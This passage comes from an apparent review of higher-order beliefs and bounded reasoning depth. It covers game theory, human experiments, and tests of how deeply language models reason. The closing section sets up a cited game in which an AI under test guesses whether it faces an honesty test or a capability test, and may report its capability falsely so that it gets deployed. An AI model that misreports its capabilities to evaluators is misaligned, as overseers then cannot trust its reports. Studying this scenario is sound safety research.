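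In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's main example, two agents each face two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. They can listen for growls or open a door, and opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again. An agent that hears a creak has reason to think the other agent has opened a door, in which case its own record of growls is out of date. To predict when the other agent will open a door, it has to track what that agent has probably heard.

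In an interactive POMDP with *M* candidates at each level, an agent at level *l* may have to solve on the order of *M*ˡ POMDPs. Ten candidates and three levels make about 1,000, and five levels make about 100,000. Solving each POMDP is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps and undecidable over an infinite number. By contrast, a level-k model has one kind of player at each level, so depth *k* requires only *k* best responses. The number of POMDPs grows so quickly because each candidate can have its own list of candidates. If all the candidates draw on one shared list, the modeller needs to solve each only once, or about *M* problems per level. Types save computation in the same way, but a shared list is hard to maintain in an interactive POMDP because agents that keep learning keep arriving at beliefs that were not on the list.

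Tracking infinitely nested beliefs sometimes takes less computation than stopping at a finite order. Luke Zettlemoyer, Brian Milch and Leslie Kaelbling showed in 2008 how to do this exactly when agents share a common prior and know how each of them chooses actions. An agent's beliefs then depend only on its own history of actions and observations, so histories can serve as types. The algorithm stores a probability distribution over states and histories and can compute beliefs of any order from it.

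The difficulty is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially. If Ann and Bob each get a good or bad signal every day, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible pairs of histories after ten days. But their beliefs depend only on how many good signals each has had, so there are only 11 × 11 = 121 pairs of counts to track. In some of the problems Zettlemoyer and colleagues consider, the stored distribution stays small enough to update exactly in constant time. In others, they have to compress it and accept some error.

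Their method therefore suits agents who understand each other's situation and lack only each other's observations. It cannot represent an agent that is wrong about how another agent chooses, whereas interactive POMDPs can, because an agent's candidate models of another agent need not include the true one.

### Finite depth in coordination games

In the electronic mail game, the argument against attacking requires more orders of belief with every message. Whether it still stops players of finite depth from attacking depends on what they believe about each other's depth. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) represents each player by a cognitive type, which consists of a bound on the player's reasoning and a belief about the other player's cognitive type. The player must believe that the other's bound is lower. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are special cases,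 and the modeller solves all of these models upwards from level 0.

Suppose level-0 generals always attack and, as before, 1% of messages are lost. A level-1 general attacks unless the enemy is, or probably is, strong. If a level-2 General A's computer has sent one message, the chance that B has received nothing is 0.5025. In that case a level-1 B holds, but a level-0 B still attacks. In the level-k model, A expects B to be level 1, so the chance of a joint attack is 0.4975. This is below the 2/3 A needs to attack, so A holds. In the cognitive hierarchy model with a mean level of 1.5, A gives level 0 probability 0.4 and level 1 probability 0.6. The chance of a joint attack is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4975, or about 0.70, so A attacks.

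Continuing upwards gives the number of messages that each general's computer must have sent before that general attacks:

| Level | A, level-k | B, level-k | A, hierarchy | B, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Under level-k, the number of messages needed grows without limit as the level rises, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy model two messages from A and one from B are enough at every level. Strzalecki proves that a single finite number of messages is enough for all players if each of them, however deep their reasoning, puts sufficient probability on levels well below their own. Level-k players fail this condition because they put all their probability on the level just below. The result still holds if some players reason without any bound, provided that they make up less than a third of the population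 and know what share they make up.

Finite depth makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it, because here too the answer depends on level 0. If level-0 generals always hold, so does everybody else. If they toss a coin, as experiments usually assume, a level-1 general sees only a 1/2 chance of a joint attack and holds, so again nobody above level 0 ever attacks. Strzalecki's theorems require level-0 generals to attack with probability above 2/3, although they may wait for any fixed number of messages first.

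Strzalecki compares his results with an experiment that Camerer described in 2003. In the early rounds, every participant who saw six or more messages took the risky action. As people played more rounds with changing partners, the number of messages they wanted before taking that action rose until it passed the maximum the experiment allowed. Strzalecki suggests that players either revised their beliefs about others' levels or came to reason further themselves. Either way, a depth fitted to the early rounds would have predicted later ones poorly.

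Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, ask how much doubt about other people's depth is needed to change a prediction. They use the global game in which attacking together pays *θ* and attacking alone pays *θ* − 1. A depth-1 player has no beliefs about the other player's beliefs, and they assume that she cannot rule out any action by the other. If she thinks *θ* is equally likely to be 2 or −1, attacking has an expected payoff of 0.5 if the other attacks and −0.5 if not, so both attacking and holding are rationalizable. A depth-2 player who has similar beliefs about *θ* and thinks the other is this depth-1 player cannot rule out either action by the other, so she can also justify both.

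The chain can extend to players of infinite depth who are almost sure that everyone else has infinite depth, almost sure that everyone is almost sure of this, and so on. In generic games of this kind, some of these players have several rationalizable actions, and so do all players with similar beliefs. In the version with noisy measurements, if the noise is small enough, both actions can remain rationalizable even when a player's measurement makes one of them almost dominant.

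This multiplicity survives because the structure theorem works by adding a doubt at some higher order, and a depth-1 player has no higher-order beliefs. An earlier paper, *All Types Naive and Canny* (Heifetz and Kets, 2012), points out that the result requires much less finite depth than Strzalecki's does. It is enough that players think that others think, and so on, that somebody may have finite depth.

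The multiplicity depends on allowing a depth-1 player to expect any behaviour from the other player. Heifetz and Kets note that experimenters commonly assume such a player expects the other to choose at random. Attacking is then worth the expected value of *θ* minus 1/2, so the depth-1 player has only one best response unless that expected value is exactly 1/2. The choice of level 0 therefore determines whether several outcomes can start from depth 1.

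### Type spaces with a coarse view

In the models so far, a player of depth 2 has no third-order beliefs about anything. But when two people look each other in the eye, each effortlessly believes that they have eye contact, that the other believes it, and so on. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses this example to motivate a different model of finite depth, in which a player assigns probabilities only to groups of the other player's types.

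In one of Kets's examples, Ann and Bob each have four types:

| Type | Certain that the state is | Certain that the other's type is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | good | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | bad | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | bad | 3 or 4 |

Ann's type 1 is certain that the state is good. She is also certain that Bob is type 1 or type 2, and since both types are certain that the state is good, she is certain that Bob is too. But Bob's type 1 thinks that Ann is certain of the good state, while his type 2 thinks that she is certain of the bad one. Ann assigns a probability to the pair of types but not to either type separately, so she has no belief about what Bob thinks she believes, and her depth is 2.

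The modeller can form the groups with the earlier check that splits types order by order. A depth-2 player can tell apart the groups that exist after the first round of splitting, and a depth-3 player those that exist after the second. Cianciaruso and Germano (2011), in *Quotient Spaces of Boundedly Rational Types*, similarly merge types whose beliefs agree up to a chosen order. For the depth limit to matter, the list has to contain types that a later round would split. The original model of Ann and Bob's signals has none, so anyone in it who can reason about first-order beliefs can reason about all orders.

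To describe eye contact, let types 1 to 4 also be certain that Ann and Bob have eye contact, and give each player a fifth type that is certain they don't. Both players then believe that they have eye contact exactly when both their types are among 1 to 4. Each of these types is certain that the other player's type is also among 1 to 4, so "both believe that both believe it" holds in the same situations, as does every higher-order version. A depth-2 player can assign this event a probability because types 1 to 4 form two complete groups. Ann and Bob therefore have common belief that they have eye contact, even though neither has third-order beliefs about whether the state is good. In general, a player of finite depth can have a belief about a high-order event exactly when it coincides with an event of low enough order. A public announcement often produces such events. In Heifetz and Kets's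 model, by contrast, players of finite depth cannot have common knowledge of anything non-trivial.

Kets (2014) shows that a model whose players stop at a finite order can have different equilibria from an ordinary type space with the same low-order beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob each name a state. Ann gets 1 for naming the true state and 2 more if Bob names the same state as she does. Bob gets 1 for matching Ann. Consider the plan in which Ann names the state she is certain of and Bob names the state he expects her to name, so that his type 1 says "good" and his type 2 says "bad". The plan is best for Ann's type 1 only if Bob says "good" with probability at least 1/4, but her beliefs do not specify this probability, so she cannot tell whether the plan is best for her. The same plan is an equilibrium in an ordinary type space where Ann's type 1 is certain of facing Bob's type 1 and the other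 types pair up suitably. Both players always saying "good" is an equilibrium in either model, because neither player needs the missing probability to check it.

Kets proves that the ordinary type spaces that preserve all the equilibria of a finite-depth model are exactly those in which the model's low-order beliefs are common belief. But for any finite-depth model in which the omitted order might matter, each of these spaces also has extra equilibria in some games. The same problem arises with rationalizability. When everyone has depth *k*, the modeller can remove the extra equilibria by solving the ordinary model and discarding every equilibrium in which two types with the same first *k* − 1 orders of belief act differently. Sometimes no equilibria remain. Kets takes this to mean that the available equilibria are too complicated for the players to reason about, and that a non-equilibrium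 model such as level-k may be more suitable.

No single type space can be universal here. Kets (2021) traces this to the fact that a player who sees only groups of types cannot rule out individual types within a group. Placing a small model inside a larger one can therefore add possibilities that the player had excluded, so the choice of the list of types matters even more than in ordinary type spaces.

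### Depth as a limit or a choice

Level-k models treat a player's depth of reasoning as a fixed trait, but people may stop because they do not think further reasoning is worthwhile. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta modelled this decision in 2016. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes their model as a cost-benefit analysis in which cognitive ability determines the costs and payoffs determine the benefits. A player takes another step of reasoning as long as its value exceeds its cost. Separately, the player forms a belief about where the opponent will stop.

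Suppose Ann's first four steps of reasoning in a guessing game take 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of effort, and each step is worth 10 units to her, so she stops after three. If she thinks the others stop after one step, she expects guesses of 33.3 and names 22.2, as a level-2 player would. She names 14.8 if she thinks they stop after two, and also if she thinks they go further than she does, because she cannot follow their reasoning that far. Doubling the stakes makes a fourth step worthwhile, and she then names 9.9 if she thinks the others now stop after three.

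Changing a player's opponents while keeping the stakes fixed can show whether she has reached the limit of her own reasoning. If Ann guesses lower against people she considers more sophisticated, her earlier guess reflected her opinion of her opponents. If she doesn't, she may have reached her limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that Alaoui, Penta and a co-author tested this distinction experimentally in 2020. The model by Ebrahimi and colleagues adds a third influence, since whom a player happens to see can change her beliefs about others even if the stakes and everyone's ability stay the same.

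Strzalecki notes that raising the bound on a player's reasoning doesn't change their behaviour if their beliefs about others stay the same, but changing those beliefs can change behaviour even when the bound is fixed. A depth fitted to choices in one experiment may therefore describe what the participants thought of each other rather than a limit on their reasoning. Even if it does describe a limit, people who stopped after two steps for a small prize may go further when more is at stake.

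## Measuring how many orders people and language models use

An experimenter can see what a player chooses, but not how many orders of belief went into the choice. The experimenter can infer that number from the choice only if each number of orders leads to a different choice. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) calls this condition level-k distinguishability and shows that it fails in a negotiation game that other researchers had used to test language models.

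Suppose two players divide three books and two hats. Each names the items they want, and neither gets anything if the two claims add up to more than the pool. A level-0 player might claim two books and one hat. A level-1 player does best to claim the rest, which is one book and one hat. A level-2 player does best to claim what level 1 leaves, which is two books and one hat. The level-2 player has reasoned through two steps but makes the same claim as the level-0 player, who has not reasoned. This happens whatever level 0 claims, as long as every item is worth something to both players.

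This problem arises in every game with finitely many actions, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat an action. The experimenter therefore has to work out beforehand how many levels the game can distinguish. For example, if level 0 asks for 20 in the game where players request 11 to 20, the game can distinguish levels 0 to 9.

Even then, the measured depth depends on what the experimenter assumes about level 0. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* repeats a version of the request game in which the numbers are in a row of boxes, running from 19 on the left down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player earns the bonus of 20 by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 chooses 11, level 2 chooses 12, and only a level-9 player chooses 19. Yet 47 of the 72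 participants suggested 19 or 20.

Their written explanations suggest simpler reasoning. Of the 31 participants the researchers classed as level 0, only 12 suggested 20, while 8 suggested 19 and the rest were spread over the other boxes. Against that mixture, choosing 11 earns about 18.7 on average, less than the 20 a player can get for certain, and the best choice is 19. A player who chooses 19 could therefore be level 9 or level 1.

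### Nested questions that need only one event

Psychologists and computer scientists often measure depth with questions about a story, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" This question nests four beliefs, but if all four people watched somebody move the cake and saw each other watching, a reader can answer it by remembering where the cake went. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that counting the word "thinks" overstates what a question tests.

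To calculate effective order, their alternative measure, they split the question into successive parts: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each part, they find the latest event in the story that settles the answer, then they count the different events. Suppose Amy and Ben put the cake in a cupboard together, and Amy moves it to the fridge after Ben has left. The move to the fridge settles where Amy thinks the cake is, but putting it in the cupboard settles where she thinks Ben thinks it is. The two-part question therefore has effective order two. In the story where everybody watches together, the four-part question has effective order one.

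You and colleagues applied this measure to the hardest questions in several older tests:

| Test | Order on the label | Average effective order | Questions that need the full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

For Hi-ToM, 2.5% is three questions out of 120. In 85% of its fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the place where the object ended up. You et al. also examined MoToMQA, a test on which Winnie Street et al. had reported that language models match adults. Its levels go up to six, partly because the person answering counts as one, but none of its statements had an effective order above three. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning.

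A high effective order rules out only the shortcut in which one event settles several layers at once. A person can still guess, or use another shortcut that happens to give the right answer, without reasoning through every layer.

### People in guessing games

In Nagel's 1995 experiment, where players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess, first-round guesses averaged 36.7. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method* reports almost the same average, 36.6, for 72 students in 2026. Both are close to the level-1 guess of 33.3, if level-0 players average 50. But a mixture of levels can produce the same average, and the 2026 experiment has better evidence than the guesses alone.

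Its participants played in pairs. Before hearing from their partner, each person proposed a guess and wrote a message to persuade the partner to adopt it. Since the partner might decide what the team did, each person had a reason to explain their thinking. Two assistants then read each message and recorded the lowest and highest levels consistent with it. Going by the lowest level, 13 people were at level 0, 31 at level 1 and 16 at level 2, and the other 12 messages were too unclear to classify. Going by the highest, 12 people reached level 3 or 4, and nobody exceeded level 4.

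The messages also show what people believed about level 0. The 35 participants who revealed a belief about players who don't reason expected those players' guesses to average 57.6 rather than 50, which would make the level-1 guess 38.4. An analyst who assumed 50 would place a guess of 38 between levels 0 and 1.

After reading their partners' messages, the participants lowered their guesses to 31.4 on average. A single exchange therefore changed the guesses an analyst would use to infer depth of reasoning.

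### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoids assumptions about level 0 by using games with a ring of players. In a four-player ring, each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with the first player following the fourth. But the fourth player has one action that is best whatever the first does.

Each participant plays in every position. In the fourth position, a participant needs only to be rational to find the best action. In the third, the participant must also believe that the fourth player is rational. The second position requires a belief about what the third player believes, and the first requires one more order of belief.

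To test whether people use these orders, the experimenter compares how they play two games that differ only in the fourth player's payoffs. The different payoffs change the fourth player's best action, which changes the best action for everyone who can follow the chain of reasoning. A participant in the third position who never thinks about the fourth player's incentives has no reason to act differently in the two games. Kneeland's key assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that people do not respond to payoffs that matter only at orders higher than they use. This assumes less than specifying what level-0 players do.

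| What the participant satisfies | Share who satisfy it | Share who satisfy nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 93% | 22% |
| Also believes that others are rational | 71% | 27% |
| Also holds second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% | 22% |
| Also holds third-order beliefs, or higher | 22% | – |

The beliefs in the table are about rationality rather than a state of nature. More than half of the participants stopped before the second order, but a model that gave everyone the same depth would be wrong about most of them.

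These results do not show whether people stopped at the limit of their own ability or because of what they thought of others. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) includes a control task that tests the simplest part of that ability on its own. Participants in a guessing game were told that their computerised opponents would choose at random between 0 and 100, so they had to find only one best response and needed no beliefs about anybody's reasoning. Of 72 participants, 59 found it, so nearly a fifth failed.

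People's guesses also depend on what they think of their opponents. In the same experiment, people guessed lower against language models than against other people, according to the survey of such comparisons in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026).

It is also unclear whether a person has one depth that carries over between games. Among the 72 students who wrote messages, choices in the guessing game did not correlate with choices in the rearranged request game (−0.02). Levels inferred from the messages correlated weakly between the two games (about 0.26), just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from using the wrong assumption about level 0 to infer levels from choices. Even so, a depth measured in one game is a poor predictor of what the same person will do in another.

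### Second-order beliefs in business

Outside the laboratory, researchers can ask people directly for a second-order belief. In *Do You Know That I Know That You Know…?*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues surveyed managers of 1,025 firms in New Zealand, starting in late 2017. Each manager assigned probabilities to possible inflation rates for the next year, then did the same for what other managers expected.

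| | Own forecast of inflation | Belief about others' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between managers (standard deviation) | 3.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Average uncertainty of a single manager (standard deviation) | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |

The averages are nearly equal, but only 2% of managers gave the same forecast in both columns. The correlation between the two forecasts was 0.68, so managers who expected high inflation tended to think that others did too.

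Managers disagreed less about each other's forecasts than about inflation itself. Likewise, Ann's and Bob's expectations of each other's beliefs were closer together than the beliefs themselves. Coibion and colleagues find that a similar model, with public and private signals, explains the narrower spread among managers.

The model also wrongly implies that the two forecasts are perfectly correlated and that a manager's own uncertainty equals the disagreement between managers. In the data, the disagreement was nearly three times as large as the uncertainty. Replacing unlimited reasoning with level-k thinking did not make the model fit the data. The most promising change was to let managers start with different views about the long-run level of inflation and be unsure of each other's views, which means dropping the assumption of a common prior.

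Coibion and colleagues also told some managers what the others thought. A control group that heard nothing put a weight of about 0.7 on their earlier forecasts when they answered again. This was below 1 partly because the second question had a different format. The weight was 0.50 among managers who heard the average forecast and 0.09 among those who heard the average belief about others' forecasts, even though the two averages differed by only 0.2 points. Second-order information can therefore have a large effect on first-order beliefs.

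The survey shows that managers have second-order beliefs distinct from their first-order ones. To estimate how many steps managers reason through, which their forecasts do not show, Coibion and colleagues also invited them to play a strategic game similar to Nagel's.

### Language models and chains of best responses

To measure depth in language models, Zhang and Sarkar needed games that could separate many levels and whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised. They altered the payoffs of three well-known games and built a new one with five players:

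| Game | Rules | Choices at levels 0, 1, 2, … |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12, and pay the bid even after losing | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower one gets 80% of what it asked for and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
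| Ring 11–20 | Choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model can work out one best response, notice the pattern and continue it without reasoning about the other players. This shortcut fails in the ring game. Subtracting 3 gives the best response until the neighbours choose 11. At that point, the pattern gives 8, which earns 18 with its bonus, but choosing 18 earns 21, so 18 is the best response.

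Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B at depths 1 to 10, where depth is the level at which the model has to play, one above its opponent's. In some trials the prompt stated the opponent's level, and in others the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past choices, which it could look up. The table gives accuracy over all depths except depth 10 in the ring game, where the right choice is the same as level 0's. The last column is for the most regular of the three kinds of history the models saw.

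| Game | Level stated: Sonnet 4.6 | Level stated: the other three | Level inferred from play: all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0% | 88.5–91.0% | 80.5–90.5% |
| All-pay auction | 54.0% | 87.5–92.5% | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 49.0% | 83.5–88.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1% | 71.1–86.7% | 55.0–65.6% |

When the level was stated, three of the models usually chose correctly even at depths that almost no one reached in the guessing and ring games. Gemma's accuracy dropped at depths 9 and 10. DeepSeek and Qwen were right about 86% of the time in the ring game, so they were not just continuing a pattern.

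Beyond depth 4, Sonnet 4.6 consistently played one level too low. Counting answers within one level of the target as correct raises its accuracy to between 91% and 100%. To find the source of the error, Zhang and Sarkar had another model extract the chain of choices that Sonnet had written down. The individual best responses were correct, but the chain was one step too short. For example, a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 60, so the right reply is 58, for a total of 82. A chain that stops one step early puts the opponent's request at 62 and leads to a reply of 60, which earns only 60.

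This does not necessarily mean that Sonnet has a limit at depth 4. Up to that depth, the prompts described the opponent in words, for instance as somebody who assumes the other is a basic strategist. From depth 5, they gave the level as a number, with a rule for working it out. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of wording and depth. Sonnet's error never exceeds one step, even at depth 10, which looks more like a counting mistake than a limit on how deeply it can reason.

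### Inferring an opponent's level from its choices

The scores for inferred levels need more care, because Zhang and Sarkar ignore the randomness in the opponent's choices when they mark answers. They generate each history with a rule that makes better choices more likely, but mark an answer as correct only if it is the best response to an opponent who always makes the best choice.

In the demand game, a level-1 opponent's best choice is 19, so the correct answer is 18. But this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time under Zhang and Sarkar's rule, even at its most precise setting, and nearly always demands less the rest of the time. Demanding 18 therefore earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the history would get no credit. We cannot tell from the scores below 3% whether the models misjudged the opponent's level or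 allowed for its randomness.

The auction results point towards the second explanation. Given the history of a level-1 opponent, the most profitable bid is 3, one higher than the bid scored as correct. Counting answers within one level as correct raises the models' accuracy in this game from 10–18% to 78–90%.

At depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game, the models asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 out of 80 trials, although they had identified the opponent's level almost exactly. Asking for 70 is the better choice here, though Zhang and Sarkar describe it as falling back on the level-0 choice. Against such a history, asking for 50 earns only about 68.3 on average, because the opponent often fails to choose the number that would earn the bonus. Accuracy fell further with noisier histories, where the opponent misses that number even more often.

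### Language models and who knows what

You et al. wrote HopToM, a test in which every certified question has full effective order, so a fourth-order question depends on four different events. In the stories, people leave the room, watch in secret, lie, misunderstand what they see, or find out later what somebody else knew. The test has 1,000 certified questions, 200 at each order from one to five, and the answers are open-ended.

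The models were GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows the percentage of certified questions that they and a group of 20 people answered correctly. The rows for step-by-step prompts and perspective records cover only the half of the test written as ordinary prose.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, answering directly | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
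| GPT-6 Sol, answering directly | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Four models, prompted to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Four models, with perspective records | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| Twenty people | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

In some rows, accuracy rises slightly from the fourth to the fifth order, probably more because of the stories than because of better reasoning. In the certified questions, deeper beliefs depend on earlier events, so the answer to a fifth-order question tends to be a location from near the start of the story. A model that guesses an early location may therefore be right by accident.

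The human results come from a small pilot in which people read three stories and could not reread them while answering. They missed 42% of the first-order questions, so memory must account for many of their errors, and their scores can't be fairly compared with those of models that had the full text. It is better to compare people's own scores on two kinds of fourth-order question. They answered 6.7% of the certified questions correctly, but 41.7% of the control questions, where several layers depended on the same event or a simpler question had the same answer. Such shortcuts could therefore have led earlier tests to greatly overestimate how many orders of belief people can follow.

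To find out why models make these mistakes, You and colleagues studied two smaller ones, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At the fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. They then blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less likely the original answer became. When the model had answered correctly, the most important paragraph described the event that settled the full question. When it had answered a shorter question, the most important paragraph was usually the one that settled the shorter question. These mistakes therefore begin when the model uses the wrong evidence, before any further reasoning could help.

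### What perspective records add

The perspective records in the table divide the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model reads the story once and writes a record for each event, saying who saw it, who saw them see it, and whose own belief changed. For each part of a nested question, the program looks for the latest record that supports that part. It starts each search from the end of the story rather than from the previous answer.

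This raised average accuracy at the fourth order from 20.0% with direct answers to 70.3%, although the 20.0% figure also includes stories written as dialogue. The best of the other prompting methods reached 48.3%. When You and colleagues replaced the model's records with correct ones on a set of 90 questions, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100%, so the errors on those questions came from writing the records. Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when the records listed only who knew about an event and left out who saw whom, and by 39.9 points when the program worked backwards through one person's beliefs at a time instead of running separate searches.

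Extended thinking, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, also raised the accuracy of direct answers substantially, to 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. Combining it with records raised accuracy to 83.2% and 85.8%. The 20.0% in the table applies to models that answer at once, so it understates what current models can do.

Question format also affects measured accuracy. When certified questions offered seven possible answers instead of being open-ended, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 89.2%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, from 55.4% to 55.6%. GPT-6 Sol therefore appears much better than Opus at handling nested beliefs on open-ended questions, but much worse on multiple choice. Opus may have gained partly by eliminating wrong answers, so its higher score is not necessarily the more accurate measure of its depth.

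### Why models do well on one test and badly on the other

When the prompt stated the opponent's level, three of the four models in Zhang and Sarkar's games maintained their performance to at least depth 8, while the models tested on You and colleagues' stories had trouble with four orders of belief. The two experiments differ in their models, and even more in their tasks.

To follow a chain of best responses, the model repeats one operation. It finds the best reply to level 0's number, then the best reply to that reply, and so on, using only the previous answer at each step. The prompt gives the chain's starting point and length, so a single description fixes the beliefs of every order. In the hallway example, the announcement that one armed burglar in five is a fugitive also fixed the beliefs of every order.

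In a story, there is no such rule for working out each belief from the one before it. To find out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks, a reader has to know which events Amy saw Ben watch, and whether Amy knew that Ben was watching Carol. Knowing what Carol really thinks may not help, and may even lead to the wrong answer. This is why the program did much worse when it worked backwards through each person's own beliefs.

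The studies also differed in how much reasoning the models could write out before answering. Zhang and Sarkar told them to reason step by step and turned on their reasoning modes where possible, while You and colleagues' main figures are for immediate answers. Extended thinking closes a large part of the gap, but accuracy on the fourth-order questions is then 60.5%, still lower than three of the four models scored on the chains.

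A model's score on one task therefore does not limit its score on the other. A model that can calculate a level-10 reply may still be wrong about what its opponent has seen, and it will then reason accurately from a false belief.

### Fixed levels and extrapolation

Some researchers doubt that language models reason through the levels, because the models might instead recognise a familiar game and reproduce a suitable answer. Results from older models gave good grounds for this doubt. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, the largest model answered 44.4 at every setting for output randomness. Each model's guesses concentrated on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels.

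Even that answer doesn't establish how deeply the player reasoned. It is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so it could come from a level-2 player who assumes level-0 players guess 100, or from a player who ruled out every higher number and then stopped.

Teo's stronger evidence comes from a game with ten rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so an individual does best by keeping everything. People began by contributing about half of their tokens and then gave an average of 0.91 fewer each round, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it usually kept contributing even when told that the round was the last. Teo concludes that these models retrieved a level suited to the type of game and did not revise it as they played.

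The conclusion applies to models that are now out of date. Teo cites tests in which more capable models do stop cooperating in the last round. In Zhang and Sarkar's ring game, newer models usually found the right answer, even though it was not in any textbook and did not follow from a simple pattern.

Models may also extrapolate from past outcomes rather than reasoning about each other. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 copies of GPT-5, a 2025 model since followed by GPT-6. In each of six rounds, every copy saw a price and decided whether to join a project. Joining paid the copy's private value, plus a bonus for each participant, minus the price. In equilibrium, the number of participants depends on the current price and not on earlier ones, so agents who reason their way to the equilibrium should do equally well whether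 prices rise steadily or jump up and down.

With a large bonus and three rounds of history, participation differed from the equilibrium by 5.6 people when prices rose, but by 14.2 in one of the orders where prices jumped around. When the copies saw each price on its own, the gap was 14.0. Liu and colleagues infer that history had helped the copies follow a trend rather than each other's reasoning.

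Other results from the same experiment weaken this inference. Without history, the order of the prices should make no difference, but the miss was 11.1 with rising prices and 18.7 in that jumping order. History reduced the miss by almost the same amount in both cases, 5.5 with rising prices and 4.6 in the jumping order. In another jumping order, the miss with three rounds of history was only 8.8. The equilibrium is also an imperfect measure of depth, because an agent who correctly expects others to miss it may do better by missing it too.

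The evidence that newer models can follow many steps when a prompt lays them out is stronger than the evidence about how many they use unprompted. When Zhang and Sarkar showed models only an opponent's past choices, the prompt did not mention the opponent reasoning about them. DeepSeek v4 Pro still wrote about the opponent's view of the model's choice in 66% of trials, Gemma in 39%, Qwen in 28% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Each model scored higher in the trials where it did so, but Sonnet had the highest score overall, so writing about the opponent's beliefs is not a reliable sign of better play. A model may also use an order of belief without writing it down, and the rate could be quite different if the other party were someone testing the model.

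## Modelling an AI system that may be wrong about its overseer

An AI system's overseer is the person or organisation that tests it, monitors it, deploys it or can switch it off. The overseer usually knows what a test is for, but the system has to guess, and its behaviour may depend on the guess. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) works through a case where the guess is wrong. A human is testing whether an AI is honest about its capabilities, but the AI thinks the human is testing whether it is too capable to deploy.

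The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows which it is and reports either "high" or "low", and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 0 for not deploying. Everything else depends on the test:

| | Honesty test (the truth) | Capability test (what the AI believes) |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The AI's capability and its report | Only the report |
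| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |

### Drawing both agents' models

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph, with circles for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, represents a game in the same way. In the diagram for the honesty test, a dotted arrow runs from the AI's capability to the human's decision. The diagram for the capability test lacks that arrow and has a different payoff for the human.

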